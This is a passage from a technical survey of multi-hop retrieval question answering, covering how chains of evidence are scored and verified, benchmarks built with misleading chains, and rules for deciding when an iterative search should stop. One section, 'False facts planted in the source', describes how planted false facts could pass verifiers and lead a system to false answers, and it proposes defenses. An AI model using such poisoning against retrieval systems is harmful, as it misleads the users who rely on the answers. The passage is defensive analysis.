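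A graph removes some of these distractors because every path has to be connected. No triple leads from *Seek and Destroy* to Kiss. But a path made entirely of true triples could still go from the song to its genre, heavy metal, then to Kiss, then to the Melbourne orchestra.

### A measurement by number of hops

Syahfaril and colleagues tested whether their cross-encoder scored the gold chain higher than a wrong one. For each of their 500 MuSiQue validation questions, they joined the gold passages into one chain and made a wrong chain by replacing one gold passage with the highest-scoring non-gold passage. They then subtracted the wrong chain's score from the gold chain's.

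| Hops | Questions | Average score gap (gold minus rival) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 371 | +0.042 |
| 3 | 100 | −0.080 |
| 4 | 29 | −0.100 |

On average, the cross-encoder scored the gold chain higher for two-hop questions, but scored the chain with a wrong passage higher for three-hop and four-hop questions. The researchers conclude that their method of scoring joined passages is reliable only up to two hops.

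The four-hop figure comes from only 29 questions, and the paper reports neither a significance test nor how much the gaps varied. The researchers write that the cross-encoder chose the wrong chain "more often than not" on longer questions, but the average gap doesn't show this, because a few very negative gaps could pull it below zero even if most were positive.

Their description of the test is also inconsistent. They first describe the gold chain as containing every gold passage, but later describe comparing two-passage chains for questions of every length, which leaves out some gold passages for longer questions. If they left passages out, neither chain in a three-hop comparison held enough evidence to answer the question, and the gap would be weak evidence of how the cross-encoder ranks complete chains. Some of the rival chains may also have been valid, because a passage outside the gold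 set can still support the answer, as Wan and colleagues found for 2WikiMultihopQA.

Other results from the same system suggest the same thing, though. The reader declined to answer 42 of the 500 questions, and in 32 of those cases it had the first supporting passage but not the second. The cross-encoder scores each passage alone when it chooses the starting points. Using it for this step reduced recall by 11%, and adding second passages recovered 5.6%.

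Syahfaril and colleagues suggest splitting the question or training a scorer for the task, but they tested neither. Splitting would probably help, because a sub-question that names Metallica matches passage B better than passage C.

### Right answers from wrong chains

A chain can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. One CWQ question asks what language people speak in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. The chain that fits the question goes from the newspaper to its circulation area, then to the languages spoken there. A shorter chain skips the region and goes straight from the newspaper to the language it is printed in. This gives a correct answer here, but it would give a wrong one for a foreign-language newspaper.

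Many rankers learn from such shortcuts because datasets usually label answers, not chains. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RJE*, trained a ranker that reads the question and a path together, and counted any path containing a gold answer as correct. The ranker still helped an 8-billion-parameter language model, whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 66.9% on CWQ and from 89.2% to 88.0% on WebQSP without it. But its training did not favor the path through the circulation area over other paths containing the answer.

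In *Reward on Path*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026) try to learn to tell correct chains from plausible wrong ones using only answer labels. They collect every path of up to two hops (three for CWQ) that leads from the question's entity to a gold answer, plus a sample of paths that don't. A small model scores each path based on the question and the path's sequence of relations.

The researchers put all the paths that reach the same answer into one "bag" and apply the positive rule to the bag, training the model to give it a high value. The bag's value is a weighted average of σ(s) over its paths, where σ maps a score s to a number between 0 and 1. Paths with higher scores get more weight, so one high-scoring path is enough to give the bag a high value. For example, if a bag contains two paths with scores of 2 and −2, their σ values are 0.88 and 0.12, and the bag's value is 0.87, which gives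 a training loss of only 0.14. If the model had to treat each path as correct, as in ordinary training, the second path alone would add a loss of 2.1 and train the model to raise that path's score.

The negative rule penalizes each path separately, in proportion to its "impurity", the share of entities it reaches that are not gold answers. For example, a path that reaches five entities, one of them a gold answer, has an impurity of 0.8.

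Neither rule is certain to separate the two *Khorshid* paths on that question alone, because both paths may reach only correct languages. The model has to learn to prefer the path through the circulation area from other questions with similar wording, where the shortcut fails. It did so here, and its score for that path rose above the others during training. GPT-4o, which an earlier method used to label paths, had chosen the shortcut.

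Gao and colleagues tested the scores on development questions with several paths to a correct answer, counting how often each method's top-ranked path was the one in the dataset's annotated query.

| Method | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the question and the path | 58.6% | 26.7% |
| Overlap between the path's endpoints and the gold answers | 75.9% | 21.3% |
| Training that ranks every answer-reaching path above the rest | 69.1% | 37.2% |
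| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 59.7% |
| Reward on Path | 88.3% | 70.3% |

Even when paths were chosen by comparing their endpoints with the gold answers, the chosen path was the annotated one for only about a fifth of the CWQ questions, so checking the answer is a poor way to tell whether the chain is right.

The researchers then used the scores to train a language model that writes relation paths. The model first learns to imitate the high-scoring paths. It then writes its own and receives a reward of σ(s) for each path that reaches a gold answer, and nothing for the others. The complete system reached an F1 of 81.9 on WebQSP and 62.8 on CWQ, compared with 76.1 and 57.9 when the scorer was trained to rank every answer-reaching path above the rest. The scores also helped older systems, with RoG's F1 rising by 5.4 and 4.1 points when it trained on the top-scoring path for each question. About half of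 the remaining CWQ failures had a matching path but a wrong answer, so the chain is only part of the problem.

The method depends on complete gold answers, which one of the paper's own examples lacks. For a WebQSP question about who Demeter's siblings were, the only gold answer is Zeus. Gao and colleagues call a path from Demeter to her parents and then to their children spurious, but it reaches Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus, who are all her siblings in Greek mythology. Measured against the gold answer, the path would have an impurity of 0.8, and the method would penalize it heavily even though its answers are more complete than the dataset's.

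### Misleading chains made on purpose

Distractors in ordinary benchmarks arise by accident or are chosen by text similarity. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) instead write misleading chains for each question in *CRiT-QA*. They start from MuSiQue and use a language model to replace every answer along the gold chain with an invented one, then rewrite the gold passages to match, so a model can't answer from memory.

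For a question with N hops, they add N wrong chains, each of which departs from the right one at a different hop. The wrong entity has the same type as the right one, such as a person or a city, but the relation is different. In the running example, the chain might go from the song to a band that performed it on tour, then to an orchestra that this band hired. Each new hop gets its own short passage, so a chain that departs at the first hop needs N new passages and one that departs at the last hop needs one. The total is at most N(N + 1) ÷ 2 misleading passages, which is three for a two-hop question and ten for a four-hop question.

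The models receive all the passages, so the test covers reading and not search. The figures below are exact match.

| Passages supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Gold passages with invented entities | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Invented entities plus misleading chains | 19.3 | 47.7 |

The misleading chains lowered scores by 5.5 and 3.1 points. The invented entities lowered them by 10.2 and 8.2 points, so most of the drop comes from the conflict with real facts or from the rewriting. Yun and colleagues did not add misleading chains to the original passages, which would have isolated the chains' effect. Their main results also give Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3 on the full test, not 47.7, a difference about as large as the chains' effect.

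Longer questions were harder, with GPT-4o's exact match falling from 43.8 at two hops to 36.7 at three and 31.9 at four. Longer questions also come with more misleading chains, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to length and how much to those chains. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

*HiddenPathQA* (Jo and Choi, 2026) also makes wrong chains attractive, by removing the clues to the right one. Its 1,055 questions, built on Wikidata, need two to six hops and never name the relations. One asks which condition Andrew could have because of his family history. The chain goes from Andrew to his father, his father's father, that man's disease, and then the class of hereditary disorders. A system that picks one relation at a time may choose "father" for the first hop, but nothing in the question prompts it to choose "father" again.

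Each question has five options, which are the correct answer, three wrong entities and "None". The wrong entities are usually of the same type as the answer and taken from the gold chain or a nearby one. Every system gets the starting entity and a small part of the graph that contains the gold path. In a second version, meaningless codes replace the entity names so that a model can't use what it remembers about them. The table shows accuracy with GPT-5-mini.

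| Method | How it uses the graph | Real names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Not at all | 69.1% | 23.1% |
| Think-on-Graph | Picks relations one hop at a time | 55.1% | 32.4% |
| FiDeLiS | Picks hop by hop and verifies each step | 46.6% | 34.9% |
| KAPING | Fetches triples similar to the question | 70.1% | 41.7% |
| FlatHolistic | Compares chains of all lengths at once | 74.0% | 51.5% |
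| TieredHolistic | Compares whole chains, shorter ones first | 82.5% | 59.6% |
| Gold path supplied | Reads the correct chain | 97.9% | 90.1% |

With real names, Think-on-Graph and FiDeLiS did worse than the same model with no graph, so wrong chains probably overrode correct answers the model already had. With coded names, the model without a graph did no better than always choosing the most common option letter (26%).

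Jo and Choi propose the two "holistic" methods. The language model first sees the possible chains of relations, with the type of entity at each step but no names after the starting one, and chooses a few. It then sees the actual paths that follow those chains and chooses among them. It sees the answer options only after that. Because the model judges whole chains, it doesn't discard a relation for looking unpromising on its own. The better method also recovered more of the gold path, with a path F1 of 69.6 compared with 45.8 for the best earlier system.

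Showing the model every chain is practical only because each question comes with a small piece of the graph. A full graph with well-connected entities would have far too many chains, so a scorer would have to prune them first.

Some of the gold chains also wouldn't convince an expert. One question asks which disease betaxolol can treat. The gold chain goes from the drug to a protein it acts on, to the gene for that protein, and then to high blood pressure, a disease associated with the gene. Betaxolol does treat high blood pressure, but a genetic association does not establish that. The same reasoning would produce false treatments for other drugs. A good verifier should reject this chain, but the benchmark would count the rejection as an error.

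### Training on near misses

A scorer learns little from wrong chains that are obviously wrong. The training loss that Lin and colleagues use makes this clear:

loss = max(0, score of wrong path − score of right path + margin)

With their margin of 1 and a right path that scores 2, a wrong path that scores 0 gives a loss of max(0, −1) = 0, so the model learns nothing from it. A wrong path that scores 1.8 gives a loss of 0.8, and training pushes the two scores apart. Researchers call such high-scoring wrong paths hard negatives.

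Fu and colleagues write that the wrong paths in their training data must include some that are plausible to a language model. They train a path encoder to place the right path closer to the question than the wrong ones. But they did not compare training with and without the plausible wrong paths, so it is unknown how much these paths contribute to the system's accuracy.

A knowledge graph could easily supply plausible wrong chains for training a scorer. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) started from the medical terms in an exam question and moved step by step to the neighbors most similar to the question and its answer, avoiding the answer itself. A language model then turned these paths into wrong options. DeepSeek V3's average accuracy over six exams was 67.0% with the original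 options, 59.0% with options written without the graph and 56.9% with options written from the graph paths. The researchers used the paths to make tests harder and did not train a scorer on them. Developers who do should check a sample by hand, because a path that avoids the gold answer may still lead to a second correct answer.

### A separate verifier

A ranking always puts some chain first, even when all the chains are wrong. A verifier instead checks whether a given chain supports an answer. Fu and colleagues use both. A trained scorer gives the candidate chains weights that add up to 1, and a verifier gives each chain a value between 0 and 1. The system multiplies each chain's weight by its verifier value, then passes the reader model a blend of the chains' vectors, mixed in proportion to these products.

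Suppose a wrong path has a weight of 0.5 and a verifier value of 0.4, and the right path has a weight of 0.3 and a verifier value of 0.9. Multiplying weight by verifier value gives 0.20 for the wrong path and 0.27 for the right one, so the right path now ranks first. But if the two paths are blended in proportion to these products, the wrong path still makes up 43% of the blend. A verifier that only lowers weights therefore leaves some of the wrong path in the reader's input, unless the system also drops paths below a threshold.

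Removing the verifier lowered F1 from 78.2 to 74.1 on WebQSP and from 75.2 to 70.7 on CWQ. These losses are the best direct evidence that a separate verifier helps, but they don't show how often the verifier was right or whether it mainly demoted plausible wrong chains or irrelevant ones.

Fu and colleagues also don't explain how they decided which training paths were useful. If they counted every path that reached a gold answer, their verifier would approve the *Khorshid* shortcut. A verifier trained on the same labels as the ranker is likely to make the same mistakes.

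### Checking each hop

A more specific test checks, for each hop, whether the source states the relation, whether the hop begins at the entity where the previous one ended, and whether the question asks for that relation. The chain through Kiss fails the second check because the song's passage ends at Metallica and the next one begins at Kiss. The *Khorshid* shortcut fails the third because the question asks about a region.

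Scoring a chain by its worst hop would also keep the effect of one error from shrinking as chains get longer. In the earlier example with scores of 0.70 and 0.50, the gap would be 0.20 at every length. But each hop would have to be scored against its own sub-question. Scored against the whole question, the right Metallica passage gets only 0.35, which would give its whole chain a low score.

Each check can reject a correct hop. If that happens 5% of the time, independently at each hop, only about 81% of correct four-hop chains pass every check.

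FiDeLiS, which verifies each step against the graph, has mixed results compared with Think-on-Graph. With GPT-4o, Gao and colleagues measured its F1 at 54.8 on WebQSP and 46.8 on CWQ, about four points above Think-on-Graph on both. On HiddenPathQA with real names, it was 8.5 points below. The two systems differ in more than the verification step, so neither result isolates its effect. Checking the graph can confirm that a triple exists, but when the question hides the relations, it gives little help in deciding whether the triple is the right one for the question.

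### The *Argo* question

In the correction that Fu and colleagues present in most detail, their system changed its answer from Boston to New York City for a question about a screenwriter of *Argo* born in a host city of the 1976 Summer Olympics. Both answers came from paths through the same person, Chris Terrio. The system found no triple recording that Boston hosted the games, so it lowered the weight of the path to Boston, and the path to New York City then ranked first.

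Terrio wrote the film's screenplay and was born in New York, but the games were in Montreal. Terrio is the film's only credited screenwriter, so nobody fits the description, and the right response is that the question has no answer.

The celebrated correction is therefore another plausible wrong chain. Every link in it is true, and it fails only because it ignores a condition in the question. The search that ruled out Boston would also have ruled out New York, but the trace contains no such search for New York. When a check eliminates one candidate, the system should repeat it on the replacement, and it should be able to reject every candidate.

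The case also casts doubt on Fu and colleagues' report that the first correction of this kind raised F1 by a median of 8.4 points across the cases they inspected. They don't give the number of cases, and if they judged others as they judged this one, some of the gains may come from replacing one wrong answer with another.

### False facts planted in the source

All these checks compare a chain with the source, so they can fail if someone has planted false facts in the source. A planted fact that completes a chain to a false answer would be on topic, connected to the other hops and present there, so a verifier that only looks for support would accept it. The misleading passages in Yun and colleagues' test are a mild version of this. The researchers wrote them to support wrong chains, and they lowered exact match by 3 to 5 points for models that also had all the right passages. An attacker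 could also try to keep the right passages from ranking high enough to be read, which that test does not cover. Sensible defenses include recording where each fact came from, limiting who can edit the source, and requiring a second, independent source for any hop the answer depends on. The studies discussed here did not test these defenses, and requiring a second source would also block true answers that only one document supports.

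## Deciding when to stop searching

A system that searches repeatedly must decide after each search whether to answer or search again. Stopping too early leaves the chain incomplete, but searching too long can also produce a wrong answer. In the running example, a system that has found the San Francisco Symphony could keep searching, collect passages about Kiss and the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra, and switch to the wrong orchestra. Fu and colleagues attributed 22% of their sampled failures to stopping too early. If that share holds for CWQ, where 22.1% of answers were wrong, a perfect stopping rule would correct at most about 5% of all answers.

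Each search leads to a new state (the question plus the evidence found so far), and the sequence of states in one run is a trajectory.

### Fixed rounds and confidence thresholds

The simplest rule is to run the same number of searches for every question. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, tested this rule on 200 HotpotQA questions with Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. Exact match was 18.5% with no search, 34.0% after one search, 43.0% after two, 46.0% after three and 47.0% after four. Stopping at the best point for each question would have given 51.5%.

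A confidence threshold, like the one in S-Path-RAG, lets the number of rounds vary. When Fu and colleagues tested S-Path-RAG with LLaMA2-7B, allowing only one round lowered F1 from 78.2 to 75.3 on WebQSP and from 75.2 to 71.8 on CWQ, so later rounds help. They don't give the threshold's value, and none of their results isolates the effect of the confidence test. They report that confidence levelled off by the second or third round in successful runs and fluctuated in failing ones. But in the *Argo* example, confidence rose even though the new answer was also wrong.

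### Waiting for the same answer twice

A model's stated confidence can be useless for deciding when to stop. In *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026), models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each round, and 96.5% of the ratings were 5. *TASR* instead uses the margin, which is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely first tokens of the answer (a token is a word or part of one). For one model on HotpotQA, the margin averaged 6.7 for right answers and 4.0 for wrong ones. Using 100 questions with known answers, *TASR* converts the margin into an estimated probability that the answer is right, separately for each round.

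TASR stops when the answer matches the one from the previous round and its estimated probability of being right is above 0.25. One question asks which 1979 film of a Shakespeare play featured the poet who wrote *Whale Nation*. After reading a passage about the poet, the model answers *Titus Andronicus*, with a probability of 0.30. With only the probability threshold, the search would have ended there. The next passage is about the film, and the model changes its answer to *The Tempest*. It repeats that answer in the third round, and the search ends.

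| HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, average of three models | F1 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds for every question | 54.0 | 3.0 |
| TASR | 57.4 | 3.1 |
| Five rounds for every question | 60.5 | 5.0 |

The three models were Qwen 3.6-27B, Devstral-Small-2-24B and Gemma-4-31B. Most of the gain over three fixed rounds came from Gemma, the weakest model, which gained 8.6 points, while Devstral gained 0.2. On Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, a much larger model, TASR did about as well as three fixed rounds and used slightly fewer calls. However, with that model on 2WikiMultihopQA, TASR scored 53.9, compared with 60.8 for five rounds.

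In these tests, the system ranked the passages once and revealed one more in each round, so it never wrote a new query. An agent that writes queries might repeat a wrong answer more often, because one wrong bridge entity affects every later search. The rule also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services hide.

### Judging whether the evidence is enough

Another approach is to train a separate model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient to answer the question. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model for this. The model outputs "sufficient: true" or "sufficient: false", and if false, it lists what is missing. For the running example, the list might contain the entity "Metallica" and the relation "orchestra it collaborated with". The system turns the first item into the next search query, and it answers after at most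 four searches.

S2G-RAG trains a judge to decide when to continue searching. To create the training data, the system was run on training questions and the evidence was saved after every round. GPT-4o-mini then had to label each saved state from the evidence alone, even if it could answer the question without it. With Llama-3-8B writing the answers, S2G-RAG reached an exact match of 43.3 on HotpotQA and 41.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 32.7 and 34.1 for SIM-RAG, an earlier system that also trains a model to decide when to continue. Removing the judge lowered S2G-RAG's HotpotQA score to 27.5, but this also removed the list of missing facts that guides the searches, so the loss is not due to stopping alone.

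*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) starts with a list of claims that the evidence must support, one for each hop. After each search, a 3-billion-parameter verifier compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair a match, a partial match or neither. The search ends when every claim has a match.

They added this rule to an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B, which often kept searching until it reached its limit of eight rounds. With claims written from the gold evidence, the rule cut searches by 45% on HotpotQA, 37% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 20% on MuSiQue, and exact match changed by no more than 1.5 points. But a deployed system has no gold evidence. When a language model wrote the claims from the question alone, the rule cut searches by only 18%, 17% and 2%. A claim written before the search usually cannot name the bridge entity, which probably makes it harder to match.

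### Estimating the value of another search

A sufficiency judge considers only the evidence the system has now. Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, train a model to compare answering now with answering later. They treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next one:

- The state is the question and all the documents retrieved so far.
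- The two possible actions are to stop and answer, or to continue with another search.
- The reward comes only at the end and is the quality of the answer, measured by F1.

The training data came from running every question for the full ten rounds. At each round, the language model answered the question eight times from the evidence gathered so far, and the F1 scores were averaged. Suppose one question had only five rounds, with the following averages (the numbers are invented).

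| Round | Value of stopping now | Best value from a later round | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Stop |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Stop |
| 5 | 0.6 | None | Stop |

The model learns to predict the values of stopping and continuing from the state. If rₜ is the average F1 at round t and T is the last round, the target for stopping is rₜ and the target for continuing is the largest of rₜ₊₁ to r_T. The second target uses the best later round, which a system in use can't know in advance, so it tends to overstate the value of continuing. During training, the method gradually replaces part of this target with the model's own predictions for nearer rounds, which vary less from run to run. In use, the search ends when the predicted value of stopping exceeds the predicted value of continuing by a margin chosen on validation questions.

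| Exact match, Llama-3.1-8B | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds for every question | 34.5 | 51.0 | 64.9 |
| Language model prompted to stop | 34.2 | 51.4 | 64.9 |
| Stop-RAG | 36.8 | 52.4 | 68.2 |

The table's results come from 1,000 questions per dataset, without confidence intervals, so the small HotpotQA gain could be due to chance. Adding Stop-RAG to CoRAG, which uses a language model already trained for multi-step search, raised exact match by 0.6 points on MuSiQue and 0.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA but lowered it by 0.3 on HotpotQA.

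When Park and colleagues replaced the two values with a yes-or-no label for whether stopping was better, exact match on MuSiQue was 33.3, worse than always running ten rounds. The label is the same whether the advantage is tiny or large, so the model can't learn which mistakes are worst.

### Why an accurate judge still stops too early

The search ends the first time a judge labels a state as sufficient, so a wrong "sufficient" label can't be corrected. A wrong "insufficient" label only adds one more search, after which the judge decides again. A judge that is right about most individual states can therefore still end many searches too early.

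Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 6.44% for their judge on HotpotQA. If this is the chance of wrongly accepting any one insufficient state, and errors in different rounds are independent, the chance of stopping too early within n insufficient states is 1 − (1 − 0.0644)ⁿ.

The true rate at which the judge accepts insufficient evidence may be about twice the reported 6.44%, because the chart's caption gives the figures as percentages of the whole evaluated set, including states where the evidence was sufficient. In another HotpotQA test of the same system, the search had found every gold page for 52.7% of questions by the last round. If the share was the same here, only 47.3% of the set was insufficient, and the judge wrongly accepted 6.44 ÷ 47.3, or 13.6%, of it.

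| Insufficient states before the evidence is complete | Early stops at 6.44% per state | Early stops at 13.6% per state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 25.4% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 35.5% |

If each search finds one fact, the judge has one chance to stop too early on a two-hop question and three on a four-hop question. The same judge will therefore stop too early more often on longer chains. To keep early stops below 5% on four-hop questions, it would have to wrongly accept incomplete evidence no more than about 1.7% of the time after each search.

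Errors are unlikely to be fully independent across rounds. A misleading passage stays in the evidence, so a judge that rejected the evidence in one round may well reject it again in the next, which would make the totals smaller. But evidence looks more complete as it grows, which could raise the error rate in later rounds.

Li and colleagues also count a state as sufficient if the search has retrieved the titles of all the gold pages. Their system keeps only selected sentences from each page, so some of these states may lack a needed sentence. The judge rated 31.6% of the set insufficient when the label was sufficient, and some of those ratings may be correct.

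Combining several stopping signals with "or" gives a search more chances to stop, just as adding rounds does. Kieback and colleagues found that each of their signals triggered in about half of all rounds, so a rule that stops on either of two signals would stop in about 75%. They tested 318 rules that used one signal or several joined by "or". Only two clearly beat always searching for three rounds, and both used a single signal.

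False matches can also accumulate within a single check. Roh and Han gave their verifier the claims for a different question, so it should almost never have found a match for all of them. It matched them all for 3.4% of questions on 2WikiMultihopQA and 19.6% on HotpotQA. Their system never removes a match, and the agent reads three sentences per search over an average of 5.7 searches. If each question has two claims and errors are independent, a chance of about 3.4% that any given sentence falsely matches a given claim would be enough to produce the HotpotQA figure.

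### The Search-R1 experiment

Luo tested how many searches a judge could save on Search-R1 without changing the agent, its search engine or its limit of four searches. On the 200 questions described earlier, a separate prompt produced an answer from the evidence at each state. The agent never saw these answers. It made 143 of its 523 searches (27.3%) when the prompt already gave the right answer. Those searches were spread over 70 questions, of which the agent answered 60 correctly and ten incorrectly. With perfect hindsight, a stopping rule could have removed 131 searches without changing any right answer.

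A right answer does not prove the evidence was complete, since the model got 18.5% of the questions right without searching. The model may have run some of the 143 searches to find supporting evidence that was still missing.

Luo then trained a judge to give a yes-or-no verdict on each state. Its average precision at ranking states by whether stopping would be right rose from 0.732 to 0.828, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the agent's exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, because searches per question dropped from 2.6 to 1.4. Average precision covers every state on a trajectory, including those the agent never reaches because it has already stopped. Luo does not explain why the 36.5% starting score is lower than the agent's 46.5% in the first test.

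S2G-RAG trains the judge to list the missing information as well, which cut wrong decisions to stop from 99 to 24. Exact match recovered to 35.5%, with 2.4 searches per question.

For the main test, Luo trained a 2-billion-parameter judge of this second kind on 3,009 states from 900 questions. Luo required the threshold to give a precision of at least 0.90 on 100 validation questions, meaning that the answer was right in at least 90% of the states the judge marked for stopping. Recall is the share of states with a right answer that the judge marked for stopping. Luo then ran the judge and threshold unchanged on 800 new questions.

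| | 100 validation questions | 800 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of decisions to stop | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Exact match without the judge | 53.0% | 44.9% |
| Exact match with the judge | 53.0% | 44.3% |
| Searches per question without the judge | 2.45 | 2.60 |
| Searches per question with the judge | 2.33 | 2.51 |

The judge removed 77 of 2,081 searches, or 3.7%. Exact match fell by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.25 points to no loss. This was within the two-point limit that Luo had set in advance. The study did not measure the resources used to run the judge, so the system may not use fewer resources overall.

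The system stopped early on 69 questions and had the wrong answer on 27 of them (39%), which Luo calls unsafe stops. Stopping early changed only six answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Most of the other unsafe stops were on questions the agent would have got wrong anyway, so accuracy barely changed. For someone relying on an early answer, the 39% error rate matters more than average accuracy over all 800 questions.

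The fall in precision from 0.91 to 0.62 is less surprising given the small validation sample. The judge decided to stop only 11 times in validation and was right ten times, and a 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 62% to 98%. Luo also chose the threshold because it reached 0.90 precision on those questions, which favors thresholds that did well there by chance. On the test questions, a threshold strict enough to reach 0.90 precision would have cut the judge's recall to 0.6%.

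### Searching too long

Search-R1 had a right answer available and then lost it on ten questions, or 5% of Luo's sample. Retrieving more evidence can replace a right answer with a wrong one because later searches often bring in distractors. In Park and colleagues' MuSiQue test, always running ten rounds found 68.2% of the gold documents, and Stop-RAG found 66.5%. Stop-RAG still had the higher exact match score, 36.8 against 34.5, probably because the language model had fewer irrelevant documents to read. Prompting the language model to stop ended the search too early, finding 64.5% of the gold documents and scoring 34.2.

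Some questions have no answer, and more searching makes a system more likely to invent one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these had a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", and others were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" Turning on search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The number of tokens used per correct response doubled.

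Xie and colleagues also varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at a limit of about seven, but it kept getting worse at declining unanswerable ones as the limit rose. On questions like the *Argo* one, which no screenwriter fits, more searching can lead a model that had reasonable doubts to give a confident wrong answer.

How long an agent searches by default depends on the model. Roh and Han's 3-billion-parameter agent used all eight of its rounds on 78–88% of questions, depending on the dataset. The 7-billion-parameter version almost always stopped by itself, but often too early. On 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, it stopped before the verifier had matched every claim.

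They then forced the larger agent to continue on those questions. On the HotpotQA group, exact match rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Running all eight rounds gave 31.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from searching more, not from choosing when to stop. Over all questions, exact match rose by 8.2 points on HotpotQA, 4.3 on MuSiQue and 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gains were similar when a language model wrote the claims.

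Whether to continue depends on the chance that the current answer is right, p. Suppose more searching would turn a wrong answer into a right one with probability g, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability h. Accuracy after more searching is p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g, which is higher than p when

p < g ÷ (g + h)

Luo's figures suggest that h is about 14%, since ten of the 70 questions with an early right answer ended wrong. If more searching would fix 20% of wrong answers (g = 20%), it is worthwhile until p reaches about 58%. If g is only 5%, the threshold drops to about 26%. The right threshold therefore varies between systems, and even between rounds, because g usually falls as the search uses up the useful evidence. If each search also carries a penalty c, in the same units as accuracy, the threshold becomes (g − c) ÷ (g + h).

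### Why partial evidence looks like enough

A passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. Work on RAG has treated these as separate questions since at least 2024, when *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had a language model judge whether a set of documents was enough to infer the answer. As Roh and Han describe it, the work used this judgment to decide when a system should decline to answer and to diagnose hallucinations, not to end a search. (One of the prompts in its appendix has the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" swapped, so anyone reusing it should correct them.)

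Many checks go wrong because they score each passage separately. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes the problem with then taking the highest score. In the running example, the passage about Kiss and its orchestra strongly supports "Melbourne Symphony Orchestra" as the name of an orchestra that played with a band. No passage connects Kiss to *Seek and Destroy*, but a missing passage can't lower the highest score. Averaging the scores also fails, because many neutral passages dilute the effect of one that clearly contradicts the answer.

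SURE-RAG scores each passage as supporting, contradicting or neutral, then feeds a summary of the scores into a small classifier that labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The summary includes how much of the answer has support, how strong the best support and the best contradiction are, and how much the passages disagree. The test set has 4,026 examples based on HotpotQA, some with a needed fact removed. F1, averaged over the three labels, was 0.91 for SURE-RAG, 0.73 for GPT-4o acting as a judge and 0.65 for the averaging method. A model that read the question, the answer and all the passages together scored 0.89, so considering the passages together seems to matter more than how the scores are summarized.

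The system can also decline to answer when its score is too low. With only 30% of questions answered, SURE-RAG lowered the share of answers not supported by the evidence from 26% to 16%.

These results may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. On HaluBench, a set of hallucinations that were not made by deleting evidence, SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.33, against 0.74 for GPT-4o. Artificial test sets can also contain cues that reveal the correct label. When Qiu, Han and Huang built a similar test from scientific claims, a baseline that used only the length of the text scored higher than their system, and they dropped that dataset from the main results.

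Finding one relevant fact is much easier than finding all of them. When Roh and Han changed their rule to stop once any one claim had a match, it stopped after the first search on 77% of HotpotQA questions and 73% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions. A judge that mistakes one strong match for a complete answer would therefore stop after the first search on most of these questions, even though they need at least two facts.

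Confidence scores can mislead too. Gemma was the weakest of Kieback and colleagues' three main models but had the largest average margin, at 9.5 compared with 4.7 for Qwen and 3.7 for Devstral. Once calibrated against known answers, the margins gave Gemma the lowest estimated chance of being right. Training can also make a judge's scores less reliable. Luo's judge ranked states better after training, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 12 to 29 percentage points.

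Memory probably adds to the problem. If a model learned in training that Metallica played with the San Francisco Symphony, it can give the right answer with high confidence after a search that found nothing useful. A judge trained only on whether the answer was right would learn to accept such states, and would then accept similar ones on questions where the model's memory is wrong. Li and colleagues' instruction to ignore outside knowledge is a sensible guard, though they did not test the judge without it.

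### Setting a threshold on whole trajectories

A stopping threshold chosen by scoring states separately can fail when the system uses it to end searches, so the following procedure tests it on complete trajectories.

1. Run the system to its maximum number of rounds on a few thousand questions, without letting it stop. After each round, save the evidence, the answer it would give, and whether each hop has support.
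2. Work out how much a perfect rule could gain by choosing the best round for each question. If that is only a point or two of accuracy and few searches, a better stopping rule is not worth building.
3. Divide the questions into training, validation and test groups. All the states from one question must stay in the same group, because they share most of their text.
4. For each possible threshold, go through every validation trajectory in order and stop at the first state that passes. Record the accuracy, the number of searches, the number of early stops, and how many of those had a wrong answer or a missing hop.
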